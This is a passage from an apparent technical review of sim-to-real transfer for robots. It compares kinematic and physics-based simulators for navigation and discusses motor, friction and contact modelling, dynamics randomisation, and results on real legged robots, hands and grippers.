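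With illustrative values of f = 10 per second and ζ = 1, a robot commanded to move at 1 m/s from a standstill travels about 19 cm in the first third of a second under the fitted model, compared with 33 cm under a kinematic model. An agent trained with the kinematic model would expect to be 14 cm farther along than it is. The error matters more for a robot that keeps moving while its network computes, because the action it picks from one image takes effect only at the next decision. Many earlier teams avoided the problem by stopping the robot after every action, which makes trips slow and jerky.

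### Three legged robots in two simulators

Truong and colleagues tested the common assumption that more realistic physics means better transfer to robots. Their task was point-goal navigation with a depth camera, on trips of up to 30 m through scanned buildings. They simulated three four-legged robots, the A1 and AlienGo from Unitree and the larger Spot from Boston Dynamics, in both Habitat and iGibson. The policy always chose a forward, a sideways and a turning velocity once a second, and only the part of the simulator that carried out these commands differed.

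In kinematic training, the simulator moved the robot to where it would be a second later, or left it in place if it would hit something, so it never slid along obstacles. In physics-based training, a simple walking controller planned footsteps and computed torques. Most physics-based tests used a better controller that follows commands more closely but is too slow to train with. Changing controllers also imitated deployment on the real Spot, where a policy has to work with a controller it was not trained with, because Spot's own is proprietary and nobody outside the company can simulate it accurately.

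The team trained three copies of each policy from different random starts, for three days on eight GPUs, and tested them on 1,100 trips in 110 buildings outside the training set. Policies trained with kinematic motion did better than those trained with physics, even when the test used full physics. For the A1 in iGibson, the kinematic policies succeeded on 62.1% of trips and the physics-trained ones on 24.2%. Testing with the same walking controller as the physics-based training should favour the physics-trained policies, but the kinematic ones still did better in all but one case. For AlienGo in Habitat, the success rates were 68.9% and 45.4%.

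### The same policies on a physical Spot

The robot tests took place in a 325 m² office lobby with couches, tables and bookshelves. The team kept a scan of the lobby out of training and returned the furniture to its scanned positions, so they could run the same five trips in simulation and on the robot. Each of the first three rows of this table covers 15 robot runs, five trips with each of three trained copies. The last row covers 30 because it combines two versions of the movement errors, one recorded while Spot moved in one direction at a time and one while it moved in all directions at once.

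| Training | Success in simulation | Success on Spot | SPL on Spot | Commands per trip | Close approaches per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, Habitat | 60% | 40% | 28 | 108 | 41 |
| Physics, iGibson | 20% | 67% | 47 | 77 | 13 |
| Kinematic, Habitat | 93% | 100% | 83 | 26 | 3 |
| Kinematic with movement errors, Habitat | 80% | 100% | 88–89 | 23–27 | 3 |

The last column counts how often Spot came within 20 cm of an obstacle. The paper calls these collisions, but Spot's built-in avoidance system stayed on and was set to step in at 10 cm, so the runs could not show what a policy would have done without it.

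All the runs used the same five trips in one lobby. Even so, the difference between 15 successes out of 15 and six out of 15 is too large to attribute to chance. The comparison with the iGibson physics policies, which succeeded in 10 out of 15 runs, is less certain.

The gap between simulation and reality is harder to interpret. The physics policies from iGibson scored 47 points higher on the robot than in the simulated lobby. The kinematic policies from Habitat also did better on the robot, but only a little, so their gap was much smaller. Because the physics policies navigated poorly in both settings, the experiment is better evidence of which training produces a good policy than of which simulator predicts a robot's score.

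The movement errors in the last row were measured on Spot itself. For each version, the team gave Spot 6,000 random one-second velocity commands in an empty room and recorded how far the result differed from the command. The typical error was 0.04 to 0.05 m/s forwards and a little more sideways. During training, the simulator added random errors of this size to the policy's commands. SPL on the robot rose by about five points, which is a small gain for 15 runs per group, but the recording took little effort and adding the errors did not meaningfully slow the simulator.

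### Too little practice or the wrong physics

Truong and colleagues offer two explanations for why the physics-trained policies performed poorly. One is that they had less practice. After three days of training, the kinematic policies for the A1 scored 12 points higher in a physics-based test than physics-trained policies that had trained for seven days. However, the team says it trained both kinds to convergence, the point at which more training stops helping. If so, ten times more steps in the same simulator would not have closed the gap, and something else must have held the physics-trained policies back.

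The other explanation is that the policies overfit to the details of a particular simulation. Habitat and iGibson both use the Bullet physics engine, so a policy should carry over between them. For the A1, success fell from 49.8% in Habitat, where the policy was trained, to 22.3% in iGibson. The drop also grew with training, from 7.8 points after 12 million steps to 27.2 after 50 million. For AlienGo it rose from 5.7 to 8.1 points, with a slight dip in between, while for Spot it rose from 14.0 to 21.6, then fell to 15.6.

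Overfitting to the first simulator would make the drop in success grow, but a growing drop is weak evidence of overfitting by itself. Suppose a policy's success rate is always half as high in the second simulator. As its success rate in the first improves from 20% to 50%, the drop grows from 10 to 25 percentage points, although the policy hasn't become any more specialised.

Spot's behaviour is better evidence. On the real robot, policies trained with full physics commanded low speeds and often got stuck near obstacles, while those trained with a simple motion model commanded higher speeds, which the robot reached. The team's explanation is that the walking controller could become unstable at speed in simulation but not on the real robot, so the physics-trained policies had learned unnecessary caution.

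*Sim2Dust* (2025) trained a policy for a wheeled rover on loose ground, first on varied, automatically generated terrain and then in a simulator that models the ground as particles. The first stage took about 17 hours for 20 million steps. The second took 82 hours for one million steps, so each step took roughly 100 times as long. The extra training made the policy more robust in some conditions but worse at higher speeds, probably because the extra training was less varied. Here too, varied terrain was the better use of training time.

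Truong and colleagues limit their claim to tasks where the policy can rely on a reliable controller for movement, such as navigation or fetching objects with ready-made pick-and-place skills. They agree that a policy needs detailed physics if it must control a robot's legs or fingers directly.

### VLN-PE gives instruction-following agents a body

Detailed physics looks more useful in VLN-PE, the Isaac Sim benchmark from *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025). It uses the Room-to-Room routes from VLN-CE, but a simulated robot has to walk or roll along them. The robots include Unitree's H1 and G1 humanoids, the AlienGo and a small wheeled robot called Jetbot. Volunteers patched holes in the scanned floors where a robot's leg could get stuck. The walking controllers could not manage stairs reliably, so the team removed every route with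 stairs, leaving 1,347 of the 1,839 unseen validation episodes.

Agents still output the commands they learned in VLN-CE. A walking controller carries them out, or the simulator uses a "flash" mode that moves the robot instantly, much as Habitat does. In the first test, agents ran on the H1 with no further training. The last row comes from the DualVLN team's own tests in *Ground Slow, Move Fast*.

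| Agent | Success in VLN-CE | Success on simulated H1 | Episodes with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 25% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| CMA | 32% | 16.0% | 15.1% |
| NaVid | 37.4% | 22.4% | 8.6% |
| DualVLN | 64.3% | 51.6% | 12.3% |

Wang and colleagues report a relative loss of 34% for existing agents. The success rates in the table imply losses of 40% to 50% for the three older agents and 20% for DualVLN. The comparison is rough because the VLN-CE scores include routes with stairs.

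Walking explains only part of CMA's 16-point loss. CMA succeeded in 21.7% of episodes in flash mode, where the simulator moves the H1 instantly, so about 10 of those points must have been lost to other changes, such as different rendering and a higher camera. DualVLN, the better agent, scored 63.6% in flash mode, almost the same as in VLN-CE, and lost 12 points when the H1 had to walk, so walking accounts for nearly all of its drop. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) gives its VLN-PE results in flash mode on the grounds that this tests planning more directly, so those scores do not measure how well the agent copes with a walking body.

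### Training with the walking controller switched on

To test whether agents benefit from training with simulated walking, Wang and colleagues trained CMA from scratch on two sets of recorded routes. In the first set, the simulator moved the H1 instantly. In the second, the walking controller moved it, so the images included sway and uneven steps. The agent trained on the first set succeeded in 21.3% of unseen episodes without the controller but only 13.5% with it. The agent trained on the second set succeeded in 18.8% with the controller, which recovered about two thirds of the loss. It also fell in fewer episodes, 18.6% compared with 25.7%.

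In VLN-PE, unlike in VLN-CE, an agent can fail by falling. The benchmark counts a fall when the robot leans more than 15 degrees sideways or 35 degrees forwards or backwards, or when its body drops too low. It also counts a robot as stuck if it barely moves or turns for 50 steps. CMA fell less often for the distance it covered after training in VLN-PE than when transferred directly from VLN-CE, with about 18 falls per 1,000 m against 23. It fell in more episodes after VLN-PE training (18.6% against 15.1%), but it also travelled farther, averaging 10.1 m per episode against 6.6 m.

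NaVid had the lowest fall rate, at 8.6%, and got stuck in under 1% of episodes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the general knowledge of its large vision-language model. However, NaVid had trouble stopping and often turned in place near the goal for more than 25 steps before it did.

Training on a smaller dataset from VLN-PE also worked better than training on a larger one from VLN-CE. The CMA agent from VLN-CE scored 16.0% on the H1 despite learning from 175,000 additional samples, while the version trained only in VLN-PE scored 18.8%. An agent trained first in VLN-CE and then in VLN-PE reached 23.3%.

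### Camera height, dim light and a reconstructed laboratory

Some of the largest effects in VLN-PE come from camera height, which has little to do with forces. The AlienGo carries its camera about half a metre above the floor, compared with 1.2 m in VLN-CE. CMA succeeded in 4.7% of episodes when moved to this robot without further training, and in 17.0% after training on images from the low camera. Raising the camera in VLN-CE training to match the H1's 1.8 m also increased success from 10.3% to 13.6% for a version without the additional data.

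The best CMA agent was trained on VLN-CE and on data from all three body types. It scored 26.9% on the humanoid, 23.8% on the quadruped and 20.0% on the wheeled robot. Each score is higher than that of an agent trained only on that robot's data, partly because the combined training set was larger. A kinematic simulator could produce much of this benefit by placing its camera at several heights.

Light mattered most to agents that rely on colour. When the team dimmed the simulated lamps from a daytime to a night-time level, NaVid's score fell from 22.4% to 10.0%, and with only a lamp on the robot it was 11.2%. CMA, which also uses a depth camera, lost less than two points under either condition. RDP, a new agent from the same team that also uses depth and outputs a series of small movements, lost none.

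The team then ran tests outside the Matterport3D scans. In ten synthetic homes, NaVid succeeded 18.6% of the time. RDP scored 28.5% after further training on 441 episodes from three of these homes. In a laboratory rebuilt by Gaussian splatting, NaVid scored 5.8% and travelled only 1.4 m on average because it kept turning on the spot. RDP scored 26.8% there before any training in the laboratory and 30.6% after. Wang and colleagues suspect that NaVid did poorly because the rendered images had slight blurring and distortion that are hard for people to notice.

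The 5.8% is probably a better measure of this reconstruction than of NaVid's performance in real rooms. NaVid did far better in its developers' robot trials, though the instructions were easier. Its successor, Uni-NaVid, scored about the same in Yu and colleagues' replicas as on a robot.

### Why the two studies point in different directions

In both studies, policies performed worse when tested with a controller that was new to them. The studies reach different conclusions about whether simulating physics during training is worthwhile, and differences in how the teams trained their policies explain much of that disagreement.

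Truong and colleagues used reinforcement learning over hundreds of millions of steps, so a simulator 23 times slower gives the policy far less experience to learn from. Wang and colleagues used imitation on a fixed set of 8,679 training episodes. The simulator ran each route once to record the images, and CMA then trained on the recordings in about a day on one graphics processor. Slow physics therefore didn't reduce the training data. Both CMA versions learned from the same number of routes, and the one with the more relevant images performed better.

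The tests also differ. VLN-PE trains and tests its agents in the same simulator with the same walking controller, so an agent gains by learning that controller's behavior even if a real robot moves differently. Truong and colleagues found that behavior learned this way did not transfer well to another simulator or to Spot. The five-point gain from recording with a walking controller is well supported for the simulated H1, but whether it holds on a real humanoid is an open question.

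The VLN-PE paper includes a small physical test in its appendix, which ran CMA on a Go2 robot in 14 indoor episodes. The version from VLN-CE failed in 13 of them, mostly because it turned aimlessly on the spot. The version with further training in VLN-PE succeeded in four and passed close to the goal in eight. To get the robot to stop at all, the team had it halt whenever the predicted probability of stopping passed one in 10,000.

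The difference between one success and four could easily be chance. Even if the improvement is real, the physics may not have caused it, because training in VLN-PE also gave the agent images from new camera heights, and in simulation those images alone made a large difference on a low quadruped. A fairer test of the walking controller would run both CMA versions from the controlled comparison on the same robot.

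### Fitted motion models in 2026

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EIDA*, followed the suggestion from the Spot experiments that a simple simulator should copy the real robot's responses rather than its mechanics. They drove a Go2 around, recorded its velocity commands, its position and the speed its software reported, and fitted two small models. One predicts how far the robot moves and turns in the next tenth of a second, given the recent commands. The other predicts the speed reading that the policy will receive. About 44 minutes of recorded movement was enough to train them. The policy, which detects obstacles with a laser scanner, then trained for two million steps in about five minutes on one graphics processor.

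On the physical Go2, in two layouts with narrow gaps, this policy reached the goal without touching anything in all 20 runs. A baseline from the same simulator with its standard motion model did so in 4 of 20. Both could travel at up to 1 m/s.

Truong's kinematic policies had reached every goal without any fitted model. This baseline did not, but its test was less forgiving. Truong's policies were limited to 0.5 m/s and ran in a fairly open lobby, where Spot's avoidance system protected them. Simple motion without any correction is probably good enough for a slow robot with room to spare, but not for a fast one in a tight passage.

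The fitted movement was not the only improvement, since the new policy also saw its last five speed readings. In 100 obstacle courses in a physics-based simulator, with a simulated wheeled robot, the team switched the parts on and off:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard motion model, no history, speed taken from the simulator | 71.7% |
| Fitted motion model only | 73.3% |
| Fitted motion, history and fitted speed readings | 81.7% |
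| Fitted motion and history, speed computed from the predicted movement | 53.0% |

Fitting the motion alone barely helped. The policy that dropped to 53.0% had an accurate model of the robot's movement, but its speed readings behaved differently from those of the robot's own software, so a simulator can get the motion right and still train a policy to misread its sensors.

The study supports using fitted simple motion models over unfitted ones. It does not compare either kind with training in full physics, so it neither strengthens nor weakens most of Truong and colleagues' claim.

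### Where a kinematic test gives the wrong answer

Even if kinematic training is usually the better choice, kinematic testing can give misleading results. *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?* (2026) reports on 16 navigation programs that a language model wrote for a four-legged robot, eight of them with a research paper to consult. Each program had to complete four trips, first in a kinematic simulator and then in Isaac Sim with physics. Six of the 16 passed in one simulator and failed in the other.

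The kinematic and physics tests disagreed in both directions. Without the paper, five programs passed the kinematic test and seven passed with physics. With the paper, six passed the kinematic test but only two passed with physics. The kinematic results alone suggest that the paper helped slightly, while the physics results suggest that it did harm. Each program had only one episode with physics, so some of the reversals may be due to chance, and no test on a real robot showed which simulator was right.

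Physics-based scores have a problem too, because they depend on the simulated walking controller. Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *HumanoidVLN*, ran four instruction-following agents on four simulated humanoids in 933 episodes. The agents fell in 27% to 71% of episodes on the H1 and in 3% to 10% on the other three robots. DualVLN fell in 27.1% of its H1 episodes, more than twice its rate on the same robot model in VLN-PE. The walking controller is a likely cause, although the two tests also used different buildings, instructions and definitions of a fall. Neither figure is a good guide to how often a real H1 would fall with its manufacturer's software.

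Full physics simulation can still agree well with reality when the whole set-up matches. Pham and colleagues rebuilt a pantry and a studio room by Gaussian splatting and ran DualVLN on the same 20 episodes in simulation and on a physical G1. The robot's final distance from the goal differed by 0.68 m on average between simulation and reality, and episodes that ended far from the goal in simulation also tended to do so in reality. There is no kinematic run of the same episodes for comparison, so the agreement could be due as much to the reconstructed rooms as to the simulated legs.

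## Motors, friction, contact and simplified grasping

Even Truong and colleagues, who favour simple motion models for navigation, agree that a policy that drives a robot's legs or fingers directly needs detailed physics. During training, such a policy can learn to exploit the physics engine's errors in modelling motors, friction and contact.

### What a physics engine approximates

Unlike most simulated motors, a real one responds late. The joints of ANYmal, the four-legged robot mentioned earlier, can turn at 12 radians a second, so during a delay of 10 milliseconds a joint can travel about 7 degrees before a new command takes effect. Gears also have some play between their teeth, which engineers call backlash, so a very small command may not move the joint at all. And the faster a motor is already turning, the less torque it has left to give. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing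 the Reality Gap*, add both effects to the simulated motors of a robotic hand:

torque = 0 while the joint is within ε of its target angle

largest available torque = τ₀ × (1 − |joint speed| / top speed)

Here ε is the width of the play and τ₀ is the torque at standstill. A motor running at half its top speed can therefore deliver only half of τ₀.

Physics engines usually model friction with Coulomb's rule, under which two surfaces don't slide until the sideways force exceeds μ times the force pressing them together. A single value of μ covers the whole pair of surfaces. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, point out that real friction can vary a lot across the surface of one object, and that a pushed object's path is very sensitive to exactly where the contact begins.

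Contact is harder still to simulate, because the engine checks for it only once per time step. If two shapes overlap at a check, the engine computes a force to push them apart. Peng and colleagues used a time step of 0.002 seconds, in which a peg moving at 5 cm a second travels 0.1 mm. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Dynamic Compliance Tuning for Industrial Insertion* (2024) describes assembly tasks in which the gap around a part is smaller than that, or negative when a soft socket has to stretch, so the peg could cross the entire gap between checks.

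### Why grasping is less forgiving than driving

A wheeled robot can usually correct a small slip as it drives on, but a grasp depends on thresholds. To lift an object between two fingers, friction has to carry its weight:

2 × μ × N ≥ m × g

N is the force with which each finger presses, m the object's mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. If the object weighs 0.2 kg and the simulator sets the friction coefficient μ to 0.5, each finger must press with at least 2 newtons. If the real μ is 0.3, each must press with at least 3.3. A policy that has learned to press with 2.5 newtons will therefore lift the object in the simulator but drop it on the real robot.

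Small position errors have the same effect. A finger that stops 2 mm short of the object exerts no force, and a stiff finger that goes 2 mm too far may press very hard or knock the object over. One degree of play in a joint 4 cm from the fingertip moves the tip by 0.7 mm. A dropped object may also roll out of reach, a failure much like the trap without an exit in Lobel and Parr's worst case.

Walking falls somewhere in between. Feet constantly make and break contact, but the robot can correct errors from one step in the next. This is probably a major reason walking policies transfer to robots better than grasping policies do.

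### Objects that attach to the hand

Many household simulators avoid the difficulty by not simulating the grasp. In AI2-THOR's standard pickup action, the agent selects an object, and the simulator attaches it to the agent's hand if it is visible and within range, which is 1.5 m by default. In Habitat 2.0, a version of Habitat with a simulated arm, the policy must bring the gripper to within 15 cm of the object, and the object then snaps to the gripper.

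Simplified grasping is the manipulation counterpart of the navigation graph, and the same defence applies. A researcher studying how an agent plans to tidy a kitchen may reasonably assume that something else does the gripping. But a policy trained this way gets full reward for reaching towards a pan from any side, with its wrist at any angle, and the pan never slips. It doesn't learn which approaches would work, so it may choose ones that a real gripper cannot use.

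Assuming that grasps always hold also makes long tasks look easier than they are. *FetchMan* (August 2026) trained a policy entirely in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid, which then walked to objects in unfamiliar scenes and grasped them using only its head and wrist cameras. The real robot succeeded in 73.3% of its attempts. If a tidying task required five such fetches, and each succeeded independently at that rate, the robot would complete the task 21% of the time. A simulated score that assumed perfect grasps would include none of this loss. FetchMan's task differs from those in the household benchmarks, so this calculation shows only how quickly such losses add up, not how much a particular benchmark score would fall.

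### Measuring the robot and fitting the simulator

The most direct remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. System identification, the standard procedure for this, goes roughly as follows:

1. Build a model of the robot from its design drawings and data sheets.
2. Make the real robot carry out a set of movements and record what happens.
3. Replay the same commands in the simulator from the same starting positions.
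4. Adjust masses, friction, damping and delays until the simulated movements match the recorded ones.
5. Check the result on movements that played no part in the fitting.

Step 2 matters because photographs do not show how slippery or bouncy something is. In *Closing the Dynamics Gap through Self-Directed Robotic Interaction* (Zhang, Achenbach and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent estimated these properties for a pool table. The agent built a simulated table from photographs and guessed a range for each physical quantity. It then played shots, tracked the balls by camera and fitted the simulator to their paths. It aimed each new shot at the part of the table where the simulator's predictions were least accurate.

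The team first tested the agent on simulated tables whose physics it could not inspect, in 25 combinations of layout and physics. After 30 shots, it predicted where balls would end up with an average error of 0.91 cm. Two standard search methods reached 3.20 cm, hardly better than the 3.25 cm of a simulator with no fitting. The hidden tables ran in the same physics engine as the agent's model, so a perfect fit was possible in principle, unlike on a real table. The team also ran the system on a small real table, where small dents in the balls and unevenness in the surface were hard to capture, but reports no error figures for it.

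Fitting can only correct an error that the model has a parameter for. *TDC* (2026) makes this point about contact in tasks where a robot presses on things. If the engine's contact rule is too simple, no choice of friction and stiffness will reproduce how a real surface behaves.

### Learned motor models

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) wanted to train the robot ANYmal to walk in simulation, but its motors were hard to model. The robot's rigid links run on good ball bearings and behave much as textbook physics predicts. Its 12 motors drive the joints through springs and several layers of control software, and an earlier attempt to describe them with equations needed nearly a hundred parameters.

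The team replaced the equations with a small neural network trained on the robot's own measurements:

- They made the feet trace wave-shaped paths at 1 to 25 cycles a second, touching and leaving the ground, and pushed the robot about by hand. All 12 motors are identical, so this produced over a million samples in less than four minutes.
- They trained the network to predict a joint's torque from its speed and its distance from the commanded angle, both at the present moment and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. The short history lets the network account for delays.
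- In the simulator, the policy chose target angles, the network turned them into torques, and the physics engine computed the resulting movement.

The network's torque predictions were off by an average of 0.97 newton metres on movements made by the trained walking policies, compared with 5.74 newton metres for a motor model that assumes an instant, perfect response.

Hwangbo and colleagues then trained policies in the same way with each of three motor models. With the perfect motor, the robot could not take one step without falling, and its legs shook violently. The same happened with a model built from the motor's real control code, which the team had tuned by hand for more than a week. With the learned network, ANYmal walked for five minutes without a failure, reached 1.5 m/s, 25% above its previous record, and got back on its feet from all nine fallen positions tested. The team attributes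 the shaking to delays that the other two models misrepresented.

The comparison is unusually clear because only the motor model changed. But the method needs torque measurements, which ANYmal's spring-driven joints provide and most robotic hands do not. Zhao and colleagues got around this by pressing the hand's fingertips with different forces, on the robot and in the simulator, and matching the real motors' current to the simulated torque.

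### From noise to randomised dynamics

No fit is exact, so a policy also has to tolerate the errors that remain. This idea goes back to the 1990s. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey built a simulator for the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with light and infrared sensors. They based it on measurements of the robot and included noise. They then evolved controllers in the simulator to avoid obstacles or seek light, and ran them on the real Khepera. The simulated and real behaviour matched best when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise. This result supports adding variation to a simulator, but not an arbitrary amount of it.

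Dynamics randomisation, the form of domain randomisation that varies physics, extends the idea from sensor noise to the laws of motion. Instead of finding the best policy for one simulator, training looks for the policy with the best average over many:

maximise over π: E[μ ~ ρ] E[τ ~ p(τ | π, μ)] Σ r(s(t), a(t))

In this formula, μ now stands for a full list of physical values, including friction, ρ is the distribution from which the software draws them, τ is one episode under policy π with those values, and r is the reward at each step. In practice, the software draws a new μ at the start of each episode and holds most of the values fixed until the episode ends.

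Peng and colleagues tested the approach on a Fetch robot arm that had to push a puck to a target on a table. They did very little to match the simulator to the arm and instead randomised 95 values. Joint damping ranged from a fifth to 20 times its default, and the mass of each part of the arm from a quarter to four times. They also varied the time between actions from step to step to simulate delays. An attempt succeeded if the puck ended within 7 cm of the target.

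| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised physics, network with memory | 91% | 25 of 28 |
| Randomised physics, last eight states and actions as input | 87% | 14 of 20 |
| Randomised physics, current state only | 83% | 8 of 12 |
| Fixed physics, current state only | 51% | 0 of 10 |

The difference between the bottom two rows is far too large to be due to chance. The team also removed one kind of variation at a time from the training of the policy with memory. Success on the robot fell to 5 of 17 when the time between actions was constant in training, and to 3 of 12 without sensor noise. Holding the puck's friction constant reduced success less (13 of 27), and holding the arm's masses constant reduced it least (14 of 22). Delay and noise mattered more than friction, which is surprising for a pushing task but agrees with what Hwangbo and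 colleagues saw when ANYmal's legs shook.

### How wide is too wide

If a policy is trained for average performance across very different simulated worlds, the best policy may be a cautious one that is good in none of them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between robustness and precision, and recommends measuring the important quantities as well as is practical and then randomising only what remains uncertain.

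Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, compared three sets of training ranges for physical properties such as mass, using TOCABI, a humanoid 180 cm tall that weighs about 100 kg. In simulated tests, a policy trained with narrow ranges (masses within 20% of the nominal value, for example) missed its commanded forward speed by 0.35 m/s on average, compared with 0.20 m/s for intermediate ranges (40%) and 0.27 m/s for wide ones (60%). A team that cannot find the best setting may therefore do better to err on the wide side, at least on this robot.

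Randomization ranges can also miss the real value. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) lists typical consequences for a walking robot. If every simulated mass is above the real one, the robot may carry its body too high and tip over. If every mass is too low, it may crouch so close to the ground that it wears out its joints. If friction is set too high, it relies on grip that the floor doesn't provide.

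Wide ranges can also keep a policy from starting to learn. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) therefore begins with no variation and increases it as the policy improves. Each simulated environment has a coefficient between 0 and 1 that scales its ranges. The coefficient rises by 0.01 when the robot finishes an episode without falling and with a speed error below 0.4 m/s, and drops by 0.01 otherwise.

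Randomisation can cover only the differences that the simulator's parameters can reproduce. Cha and colleagues show that changing mass, friction or damping always has the same effect on the robot's motion as adding some extra torque at its joints. The engine's parameters can produce only certain patterns of extra torque. If the real robot differs in another way, such as having joints that flex slightly like springs, widening the randomisation ranges cannot cover the difference. They tested this in simulation by adding joint flexibility that no policy had met in training. Of three policies trained with ordinary randomisation, two made the robot collapse and one left it standing still.

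Their alternative is to generate the extra torques directly. At the start of each episode, the software creates a small neural network with random weights, which turns the robot's current state into extra torques of up to 50 newton metres per joint. Half of the simulated robots receive no extra torques, so that the policy also learns to walk normally. With springy joints, policies trained this way still walked at 0.36 m/s when told to walk at 0.8 m/s.

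Randomisation in general helps less as conditions move away from those in training. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 methods for training robust policies, including dynamics randomisation, in simulation under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. On average the robust methods beat ordinary training, but both got markedly worse as the disturbances grew. The disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict which disturbances it would handle well.

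### Policies that adapt while they run

A policy need not be cautious if it can infer the physical conditions around it. For example, if a robot pushes a puck and the puck moves less far than expected, this is evidence about friction. Online adaptation uses such evidence during the run, without further training.

One method trains a separate network to estimate quantities such as mass and friction from recent movements and gives the estimates to the policy. Its designers must decide in advance which quantities matter. Peng and colleagues instead gave the policy network a memory that summarises all its past observations and actions, and the network learned what to store. During training, a second network that evaluates the policy's actions receives the true physical values, which makes its evaluations more accurate. The policy never receives them, so it can run on a robot whose physical values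 are unknown.

The policy with memory did best on the real arm, but it had only 28 runs and the policy that saw eight past steps had 20, so its lead may be partly luck. It still succeeded 91% of the time with a packet of crisps stuck to the bottom of the puck, which reduced the friction and made the contact uneven. Memory probably also explains how such extreme ranges could work, because the policy doesn't have to find one way of pushing that suits every puck.

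Memory helps only with differences that resemble something in training. Cha and colleagues' policies also had memory, yet some of them collapsed when the joints became springy.

### Walking policies on real robots

Walking on firm ground is the clearest success for zero-shot transfer. Hwangbo and colleagues used their policies on ANYmal for over three months without changing them, during which they added up to 2 kg of equipment to the robot and fitted a new drive with a spring three times as stiff. Cha and colleagues transferred policies from three training methods to the robot TOCABI, which walked with similar accuracy under each of them on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor.

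The methods' results differed once the conditions became unusual. The team fitted TOCABI with different feet, each 3 kg heavier, added batteries to its body and had it walk across a gym mat 6 cm thick. With ordinary randomisation, all three trained policies fell. With random pushes in place of most of the randomised physics, some got across and others fell or veered off. All three policies trained with the random torque networks crossed. Three policies per method is a small sample, but the difference between ordinary randomisation and the torque networks fits the results in simulation.

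"Zero-shot" can also conceal some trial and error on the robot, even when the policy trains only in simulation. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes a walking policy that held its ankles much too stiffly when the team first ran it on a G1. The team added rough ground to the simulator and retrained, and the new policy ran on the robot without any training on real data. After their first fall-recovery tests, Hwangbo and colleagues similarly loosened a limit on joint speed, which raised the success rate to 100%.

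Randomisation remains essential for machines that balance. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) tested a policy trained without it. In simulation, the policy was only slightly slower than the randomised one and stayed upright about as often, but on the physical bicycle it caused strong vibrations and an immediate fall. Nobody could have predicted this from the simulated scores, because the simulator used the same physics the policy had trained on. The team ran its randomised policies 79 times on a real trail over four days and measured how far the bicycle got before falling.

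### Hands and grippers on real objects

Results for hands are much less consistent. *UniBYD* (2025) reports success rates above 95% in simulation for a multi-fingered hand but an average of 62% on the real robot, even though the team moved the hand to the simulator's exact starting position before each attempt.

Policies transfer better to real robots on tasks that don't need fine control of force. In *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026), a policy trained in simulation selects where on an object to push. A separate controller then uses a simple physical model to compute the movement in real time, much as a waypoint agent relies on other software to drive. The team adjusted a few mass and stiffness values for the real hardware. In 10 real trials per letter-shaped object, nearly all the letters reached their targets every time. Moving an object with the help of surrounding surfaces worked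 in 22 of 25 trials, and the team attributes the failures to camera tracking errors.

The form of the policy's output also matters. FetchMan's policy outputs small changes to the robot's joint angles. A version that had the same amount of training but output the angles themselves grasped objects in 16.7% of tests on the robot and never succeeded in walking to an object and then grasping it. Peng and colleagues' arm also used changes relative to its current position. Small changes keep the commands close to zero, so an offset between simulated and real joint angles probably does less harm. FetchMan's choice of vision network mattered about as much as the form of its output.

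Zhao and colleagues tried to control force itself. Their hand has 120 touch sensors on each of its five fingertips. Simulating the deformation of 600 rubber sensors would be too slow, so the simulator only measures how far each sensor point has sunk into the object and uses the rubber's measured stiffness to convert that depth to a force. It also randomises friction, damping and the motor properties described above. The simulated hand learned to grasp by hanging upside down and catching objects that fell towards its palm.

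On the real hand, gripping force rose roughly in proportion to the commanded force, and the hand held irregular objects that were not used in training. The team counted successes only for a different skill, turning a cube in the hand by 90 degrees at a time. Over ten trials, the policy averaged 25 consecutive turns before failing, with a range of 8 to 55. Without touch information, it managed about one. Touch therefore seems worth simulating, even crudely. But the team only demonstrated grasping, so there is no success rate to compare with UniBYD's 62%.

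Another approach leaves the simulator unchanged and makes the robot more tolerant of errors. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, trained a pick-up policy with a rigid simulated gripper, then ran it on a robot with a gripper that flexes slightly on contact. When the table was 6 mm higher than expected, the rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts and the flexible one in 63.3%. Emergency stops fell from 53.3% of attempts to 16.7%. All four percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, so each gripper probably had 30 attempts or a multiple of 30. With 30 attempts, the rise from 11 lifts to 19 could be partly chance, but the fall from 16 emergency stops to 5 is harder to attribute to chance.

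With the rigid gripper, a 6 mm error made a policy trained with domain randomisation fail nearly two times in three, though an error that small would not matter for most wheeled robots. Peng and colleagues had varied the height of their simulated table by 2 cm in either direction, but their arm only had to push a puck, whereas a gripper has to close its fingers around something just above the surface. Zero-shot transfer is routine for walking on ordinary floors and fairly dependable for pushing objects that a camera can track. It works often enough for demonstrations of grasping with fingers, but not reliably, and contact physics is still a serious obstacle for tight insertions.

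### A general-purpose model with simulated experience

In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (September 2026), He, Xie and colleagues tried a form of transfer that involves no training in the simulator. They connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to a wheeled robot with two arms and asked the model to press a lift button. It looked at camera images and wrote short programs to move the robot. In some trials it also received files from a simulated version of the task, either the robot's exact geometry or a record of one successful simulated attempt with its images and commands.

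| Material supplied | Real trials | Average time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 740 s | 432–980 s |
| Robot geometry from the simulator | 3 | 348 s | 284–409 s |
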